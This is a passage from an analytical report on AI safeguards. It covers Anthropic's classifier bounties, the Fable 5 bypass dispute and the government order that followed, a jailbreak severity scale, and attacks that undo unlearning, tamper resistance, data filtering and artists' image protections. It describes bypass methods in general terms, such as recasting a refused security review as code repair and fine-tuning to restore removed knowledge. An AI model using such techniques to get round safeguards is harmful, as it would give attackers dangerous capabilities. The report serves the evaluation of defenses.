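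To repair a flaw, Anthropic says it can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in another hour or two, although release may take days. It allows weeks or months for flaws that require a new design. In one experiment, the company split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier bounty into an older and a newer half, and trained a classifier on machine-written variations of the older half. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A series of quick repairs could therefore gradually make the product worse for biologists.

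Government testers found at least one flaw of that kind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked several versions before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the resources they were given, including models with and without safeguards, design documents, a record of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores. Few criminals would have any of this, but it made the tests properly adaptive, and the testers found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually. It restructured the defense in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others of the same type. The testers later built software that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

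Both governments have confirmed the collaboration, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Neither statement says how long any version lasted, so the account of what broke and what changed comes from Anthropic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a member of the British team similarly complains that outsiders have little idea how hard models really are to break, because it looks very easy on Twitter and may look hard in company papers.

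### The January 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced the old design's main weaknesses to its two classifiers working separately. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless-looking pieces, or get Claude to answer in disguised language that seemed innocent without the prompt. These attacks also made Claude less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The researchers took the gap between the two attacks as a warning that somebody might find a third that weakens Claude even less.

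Anthropic's first change was a single classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, so Anthropic put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it to screen all traffic. In the final version, a linear probe does this screening. The probe takes numbers that Claude already computes while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds them up to get a score. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each leads only to a second check.

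Paid attackers tested four versions of the defense, each with eight questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The compute figures are for the classifiers alone, relative to the old pair.

| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Answered all eight | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
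|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | none at full detail | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (January 2026) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers of early 2025. It also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the early 2025 figure. In the table, the old pair of classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

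The evidence for greater security is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a universal jailbreak. Nobody had found one in the 2024 prototype either, although CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the final version's result as a first for Anthropic's approach. The advance was to match the prototype's result while refusing one request in 2,000 instead of almost half.

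Luck could also explain part of the result. The old pair had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, or 1.14 per 198,000. If jailbreaks occur randomly at a constant rate, a defense no better than the old pair would have none in a test of this size about a third of the time (e^−1.14 ≈ 0.32). The count of serious jailbreaks is somewhat stronger evidence of improvement. At the old rate, the expected number is 3.7, and the chance of seeing one or none is about 12%.

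So the final version is probably stronger than the old pair, but this test can't show that it is stronger than the two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. On February 17, 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026).

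### What a certificate would certify

Whether Constitutional Classifiers have been broken depends on the version. Between 2024 and January 2026, Anthropic described at least six versions, which differed in their training, their refusal rates or the models they ran on. Attackers broke several of them, but the method remained in use. The versions share a written list, training examples made from it, and software that scores conversations as they happen. The classifier is no longer fully separate from the model, since the probe works on Claude's own internal numbers. The changes are likely to continue, and Anthropic warns that the classifiers on its later model Claude Fable 5 "might change over time."

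A certificate for the method could remain valid for years, but a buyer would learn very little from it, because it would cover both the prototype that refused 44% of traffic and the version that members of the public beat in a week. A certificate for one version could be based on tests of the software in use, with a stated refusal rate and list of weapons, but it would go out of date with the next repair, possibly within days. If recertification were slow, a company might leave a known weakness unfixed to keep its certificate, which would be worse than having no certificate.

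Anthropic's own reviews have become broader and more frequent. In May 2025 it promised to reassess its safeguards at least once a year. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all of its models together, and Anthropic expects to issue a new one every three to six months.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that, despite that schedule, contractors' chats had run without the bioweapon classifiers for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the scale in its headline, and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Anthropic first deployed these classifiers in May 2025, so an eleven-month gap must still have been open in February 2026, when the first Risk Report listed them among its protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical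 and biological weapons "very low but not negligible." No one needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers in those chats. An auditor who tested only the classifiers would have missed the problem, which was that they did not cover every chat.

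## Claude Fable 5: a bypass report, a government order and a severity scale

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest model three days after its release, because outsiders had reported a way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass had unlocked nothing dangerous. The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic has since drafted one.

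### Launch and first claims

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defense, while anyone could use Fable 5.

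According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models, the company modeled Fable 5's defense against hacking on Constitutional Classifiers, using the same two stages, a probe and a classifier. When the system blocks a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. In a static benchmark test with undisguised requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average.

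Anthropic judged its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break, but UK AISI's testers broke them more easily than that suggests. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), citing the launch documents, reports that the testers had a jailbreak working in single exchanges within hours and in longer agent tasks within days. The jailbreak apparently wasn't universal, since Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The testers behind the AI Security Leaderboard found none either.

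Shortly after the launch, a hacker who posts as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and published screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic said Pliny had got the model past its own refusals, which is possible with nearly every chatbot, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have settled the dispute, and others cannot reproduce the result from screenshots alone.

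Other outsiders counted successful jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bug-bounty firm 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The firm had to stop testing when access ended, so 11 is a minimum. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on both models with 7,826 harmful requests. It found that both resisted most attacks, that fixed disguises almost never worked, and that most of the successes came from adaptive attacks. Neither count shows how much harm a successful jailbreak would have allowed, which was the subject of the argument in Washington.

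### The order of June 12

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives an account of the next two days, much of it from unnamed sources. On Thursday evening, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

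The controls barred foreign nationals, including many Anthropic employees, from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a fear that a China-linked group might gain access to Mythos through the bypass, but this claim rests on anonymous sources. Amazon said only that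 governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

The order is weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Officials also had to decide within a day, and they may have thought a needless shutdown was a smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous model online.

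On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security risks and deal with them, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

### What the researchers had got past

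The fullest outside description of the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's report and, according to her account quoted by Willison, was not paying her. According to the summary of her findings in *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. The model refused to review it for security problems but cooperated when they presented the same job as ordinary repair work. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate flaws.

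She says the researchers then turned the model's output into test scripts by hand. Anthropic's account is slightly less favorable to the company, because it includes one case in which the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's main defense was that weaker models could do the same. It reported that in its own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in Amazon's report, and every model tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals gave these results some support in an open letter saying that GPT-5.5, Kimi and others could review code in a similar way. However, the signatories wanted the models back for their own work, and the letter was not a repeat of the tests.

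If the tests are right, an attacker gained nothing from the results in Amazon's report. The tests don't show how well the same technique would have worked on harder code. The researchers used code with known flaws, and it isn't surprising that weaker models could find those. The government worried that someone might get Fable 5 to find a flaw that no other public model could, since the model behind the classifiers was Mythos. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. The published evidence supports that claim for the cases in the report, but there is little evidence about other cases.

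Anthropic's rebuttal also addresses only Amazon's report. CNAS writes that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies. If those companies found something worse, it has not come up in the public debate.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the safeguards had failed at all. She argued that a model is of little use to defenders if it can't repair code and test the repair. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, disagreed, arguing that the restriction was meant to prevent cyberattacks and that people had bypassed it within days. They disagree partly because Anthropic set Fable 5's filter to block more than the company considered dangerous.

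### The safety margin

Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score 70 or more. A developer that trusted the scores would block requests scoring 70 or more, while a more cautious one would start blocking at 40 and also stop many harmless requests that score from 40 to 69.

Now suppose an attacker finds a rewording that lowers any score by 20 points. A harmful request that used to score 75 now scores 55, so it gets through if the limit is 70 but is still blocked if the limit is 40. At the lower limit, the rewording does work on a harmless request that used to score 50, because its score falls to 30. The attacker has bypassed the classifier at either limit, but with the margin in place has only obtained help that was safe to give. A rewording that lowered scores by 40 points would get the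 harmful request through despite the margin.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, and says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was minor.

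The margin is a sensible precaution, but it makes claims of a break harder to check. Outsiders can see that a request got through but not whether the developer was willing to allow it, and a developer under pressure has a reason to say it was. Anthropic warned at launch that its safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests. It didn't publish a detailed list of what the classifiers should and should not stop until July, after the dispute.

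On that list, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, are part of security professionals' normal work, but Fable 5 should block them until Anthropic can better control who gets access. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large share as part of the margin. Benign uses include repairing simple or already identified flaws, and blocking them is a mistake.

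Amazon's test covered more than one of these groups. Repairing known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because exploit development is listed as high-risk and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic responds that much weaker models could write the same demonstration. That is a good reason to think it did little harm, but the safeguards still let through a kind of output they were supposed to stop.

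Fable 5's filter failed within days to block something it was set to block, but nobody has publicly shown that it failed at its main purpose, keeping Mythos-level hacking ability away from the public. Schneier's "within days" and Anthropic's "minor" are therefore compatible.

### The repair and its price

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that is too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not new methods attackers develop in response.

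Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic didn't claim that CAISI had verified it. If CAISI also considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its opinion doesn't explain why they needed replacing.

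The new classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. According to the open letter, the protections were already so aggressive on launch day that security professionals were joking about them. The Resilient Cyber article reports the same problem. Its writer was using Fable 5 to look up research on jailbreaks when the system switched the conversation to Opus 4.8.

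For the cases in the report, the repair probably mattered more to the government than to attackers. A blocked request now goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had named as one of the models that could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request, a user who tries Amazon's technique may get much the same result. The repair can still help on harder code, where Fable 5 would do better than Opus 4.8.

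Moussouris had predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic has since partly accepted her view. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, says the model may look for flaws in source code for any user. In June, getting a less capable Claude model to do this had counted as a jailbreak serious enough to take that model offline. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches customers, because attackers are more likely to need those. Its safeguards also produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

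### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. If some jailbreak always exists, finding one is not enough to condemn a model, and people need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. Anthropic began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July.

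The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A reviewer first scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Experts in hacking get significantly faster or better results |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
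| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many tries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns hacking skill and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using chatbots, so a jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week might still give a hacker something no other tool can. Poor output lowers the gain, because an attacker who has to find the one working exploit among twenty still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

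The reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below and calls the scale logarithmic in spirit. That is a reason to add the scores. If risk is roughly the product of gain (g), breadth (b), ease (e) and discoverability (d), then log(risk) = log g + log b + log e + log d. When g is zero, the product is zero and has no logarithm, so that case needs a separate rule.

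Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to illustrate the effect of time. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the gain is zero. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the reviewer's discretion, and the calculation still starts from the tools available on the day.

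### What the scale leaves to judgment

With the scale, the two sides in June could have focused their disagreement on how much capability Amazon's technique added. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique had no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0, even though it was about as easy to find and use as a jailbreak can be. An official who thought it could reach Mythos-level abilities would have had to argue for a higher gain, ideally with an example that weaker models could not match. Settling who was right would still have required more tests on harder code.

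Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless database-attack example from common tutorials is CJS-0. Cases between these extremes are harder to rate. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public trick that gives only slight help, but on almost everything, might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that gives expert-level help on a few targets might score 4 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 7, so the formula alone would rank it well below the public trick. If the technique leaks, its discoverability rises to 4 and its total to 11, with no change in what it can do. Somebody has to decide before a leak whether to treat it as urgent.

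A jailbreak's severity score also depends heavily on which tools a reviewer counts as already available to attackers. Anthropic compared Fable 5 partly with its own Opus 4.8. Under this approach, each stronger model a company releases makes jailbreaks of its next model look less severe. This is reasonable when judging one jailbreak, since attackers could use the older model instead. But attackers' abilities could rise steadily even if every jailbreak in a series scored low, so the scale can't replace a judgment about whether the models themselves are safe to release.

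The article in Resilient Cyber raises a different problem, drawn from experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave people a common language, but many organizations used its scores to decide what to repair first. The basic score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed the affected system is. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies. Anthropic's axes have a similar gap. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

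CNAS proposes four axes of its own: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through long agent tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the jailbreak. Anthropic has no separate axis for long agent tasks, which seems a real omission for hacking, where an attack can take hundreds of steps. The larger difference is that CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the scoring, reproducing each reported jailbreak and testing it on other companies' models.

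The most obvious objection is that Anthropic helped write the scale that rates its own failures. It published the draft within weeks of arguing that a bypass didn't matter because weaker models could do the same, and the zero-gain rule turns that argument into policy. The rule is still a good one, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities is not an emergency. Amazon's involvement eases the concern slightly because its researchers reported the bypass, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to AI models and might prefer low scores too. The ban on lowering a score stops a company from overruling a high result, but a company that assigns the four scores itself can set them low from the start.

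The Resilient Cyber article suggests handing work on the severity scale to an independent group such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. The article's writer is a founding member of that scoring project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Moving the scale there would bring in other participants, but the companies would still be involved.

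For now, reports of jailbreaks go to the developer. Anthropic has opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and has promised to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It says it will notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but it decides which ones are significant. Under proposals for an independent reporting body, the company would no longer make that decision.

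Anthropic was still using the same four axes in September. In its document for Fable 5.1, the company said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for that model, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. It described a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, and universal on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. In June the company had said that nobody had found any universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The September statement is weaker, because a universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work to find could be rated below critical.

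## Protections that cannot be updated after release: open models and artists' images

Anthropic could add a new classifier to Fable 5 after a bypass because the model runs on servers the company controls. Developers who publish a model's weights and artists who post pictures can't update the protection on copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can attack it in private for years, and a successful attack then works on every copy already in circulation.

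*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" of a published model. Attackers can also share their results more easily when a model's weights are open. Someone who strips the protection from an open-weight model can upload the stripped version for anyone to use, whereas others must learn a jailbreak for Fable 5 to use it, and Anthropic may soon block it.

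### Removing knowledge after training

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so every copy of the model keeps its effects, but fine-tuning easily removes them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of text, adjusting the weights slightly at each step. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo earlier tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps.

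Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal training because it tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, so that a jailbreak could not retrieve it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) introduced the best-known method, first called CUT and now known as RMU. RMU trains the model to shift its internal activity away from the usual pattern on dangerous text and to keep it close to the original on ordinary text.

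Li and colleagues measured the result with a multiple-choice test they wrote. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but leave out the most sensitive material. RMU cut one small model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. The researchers then tried to read the missing answers from the model's internal activity. They did little better than chance, so they concluded that RMU had not merely hidden the knowledge.

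*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, September 2024) showed that models mostly kept the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. With access to the weights, the researchers raised the biology score of a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, from 29.9% to as much as 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They designed their attacks to teach the model few or none of the answers, so it must have had the knowledge already. Another unlearning method held up better, with a top score of 47.4% under attack, but it had also done more damage to the model's general knowledge.

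RMU's developers proposed it mainly for models on a company's server. They never claimed that it would protect open-weight models, and they wrote that it did not prevent relearning in them. About six months after publication, Łucki and colleagues refuted the developers' claim about what RMU does to knowledge. Their result still matters for closed models because one attack reached 53.9% by changing only the text the model read, although the researchers needed the weights to develop it.

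### Training against tampering

TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published in August 2024, was built for open models. It starts from a model that has already had some unlearning. In each round of training, software simulates several fine-tuning attacks on the model and measures how much dangerous knowledge each would bring back. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights, the training looks for the θ that minimizes

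λ₁ · E[D(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here D measures how far an attacked model has recovered the dangerous knowledge, E averages over the simulated attacks, and R measures the loss of other abilities. The two λs set how much each part counts. R is there to prevent a developer from making D tiny by filling the model with noise.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 fine-tuning attacks. The TAR model's biology score after an attack averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for a model with no protection. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across three versions of the model, one each for biology, chemistry and hacking.

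Averaging results across attacks makes a defense look stronger than it is, because an attacker can use whichever attack works best. Suppose 25 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy, the same as guessing, and a 26th restores it to 70%. The average is below 27%, even though one attack has removed the protection.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR in December 2024, about four months after its release. They reran three of the TAR team's own attacks several times each, and the most successful run of each attack raised the biology score from about 25% to above 60%. The original figures were accurate, but the results depended a good deal on chance. The TAR team had also reported an attack that largely broke the protection, but gave it little weight in their claims.

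Those claims have since become more modest. Qi and colleagues describe the original claim as resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, tested against 28 attackers. A later revision of the TAR paper, which cites the re-test, claims resistance to "hundreds of steps."

TAR's release also shows that a developer can publish corrected weights but can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. The standard test underestimated the first model's knowledge, partly because of how the questions were presented and the answers scored. When Qi and colleagues changed both, the model scored above 45% without any tampering. After finding an error in the training data, the TAR team independently released a second version in October 2024 that no longer had the problem.

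The second version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and it scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. Some of its apparent ignorance of dangerous biology may therefore have resulted from general damage to the model.

Qi and colleagues grant that tamper-resistance methods may make attacks harder, and they do not argue that tamper-resistance is impossible. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested more recent defenses against simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning, and attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Many of these defenses were meant to resist only fine-tuning, and TAR's makers, for instance, had explicitly excluded jailbreaks. That limits what the result refutes, but developers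 still have to worry about both kinds of attack, because an attacker with the weights can use either.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues instead kept text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. If a model has never been trained on such text, it has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover, and the attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning.

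The researchers filtered the training text in up to two stages. Software first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms and approved the roughly 92% that contained too few to be flagged. A classifier could then select which of the flagged documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about one in twelve.

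Deep Ignorance reports training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and finding no loss of unrelated abilities in those trained on filtered data. These models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered-out knowledge, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, a defense that Nasr and colleagues later beat in a different test.

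Filtering has serious limits, and most of the evidence for them comes from O'Brien and colleagues themselves. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breakers helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. This may matter less than it seems, since a person who already has the text could simply read it. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behavior such as writing abuse. Going further and training the model on deliberately false biology didn't help.

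The models were small, had not been trained as chatbots, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount," because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can easily run thousands more. They are more hopeful that attackers will struggle to find good training text. The weapons-knowledge test and its accompanying text cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

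### Filtering in 2026

The cost of reversing filtering is now in dispute. In January, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) described restoring the missing content as reasonably efficient for a developer but "still quite expensive for an adversary." In October, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost for their own largest model at under $80 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

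Maiwald and colleagues studied models that process protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the larger models clearly worse at predictions about viruses and barely affected other predictions. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until the models matched unfiltered ones. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost $47 to $79 in rented computing time.

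The 3-billion-parameter model needed roughly three to six times as much computation as the one with 650 million parameters. If cost grew only in proportion to size, a model with 300 billion parameters would take about $5,000 to $8,000. This is a guess about a model far larger than any tested, but that amount would not stop a well-funded group. The estimate also leaves out the cost of finding data. Most viral protein sequences are public, but good text on building a weapon may not be.

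Maiwald and colleagues also write that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. That is the cost of running the longest attack in the study, which they treat as achieving full recovery. However, *Deep Ignorance* reports that its models were still resisting when the attack ended. An attacker could therefore spend this amount without clearly succeeding, and the cost of success remains unknown. The experiment on protein models is better evidence that filtering can be cheap to reverse, although the result may not apply to chatbots.

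A newer method combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a model with 1 billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one. If the method raised the computing bill for the protein model by the same factor, the bill would still be less than $2,000, so the main obstacle would again be finding enough text. The result, published in November 2026, comes from Glarou and Jaggi's own tests, as the first figures for RMU and TAR came from their developers' tests.

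### Changing a picture to protect it

Researchers at the University of Chicago released two tools to protect artists' pictures, Glaze in March 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. Both make small changes to a picture's pixels that people barely notice but that mislead an AI model. The altered pictures are adversarial examples used for defense, and the artist has to apply the protection before an attacker tries to defeat it.

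Glaze is meant to stop people from fine-tuning an image generator on one artist's work to imitate that artist's style. It alters pictures so that a generator trained on them would learn the wrong style. For example, a model might process a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting. Nightshade is aimed at companies that collect pictures in bulk. It alters a picture so that a model processes it as a different subject, such as a cat instead of a dog. A generator trained on enough of these pictures may start to draw cats when prompted for a dog.

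In June 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that people could easily bypass every existing protection against style imitation with ordinary image tools. Participants in a user study judged the imitations. The protections tested had been downloaded millions of times, and Hönig and colleagues warned that artists who relied on them had a false sense of security. Glaze had been available for about fifteen months by then, so it took at most that long to break.

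The Glaze team responded with an update meant to withstand the attack. An update helps protect pictures that an artist has not yet posted, but it cannot protect old versions that other people have already saved, even if the artist processes the picture again and replaces it online. On the project's website, the team warns that Glaze is not a permanent solution and that a future technique could expose art it had protected earlier.

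Nightshade has a different purpose, so the study of style imitation did not settle whether it worked. LightShed, which researchers in Britain, Germany and the United States presented in 2025, challenged Nightshade more directly. It recognized nearly all Nightshade pictures in their tests and could remove the changes Nightshade had made.

Removing a watermark is a related attack that makes a picture harder to identify as AI-made. Once a picture's Glaze protection is removed, however, a generator can be trained on it to copy the artist's style, and the artist cannot undo that training.

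### What a delay is worth for model weights

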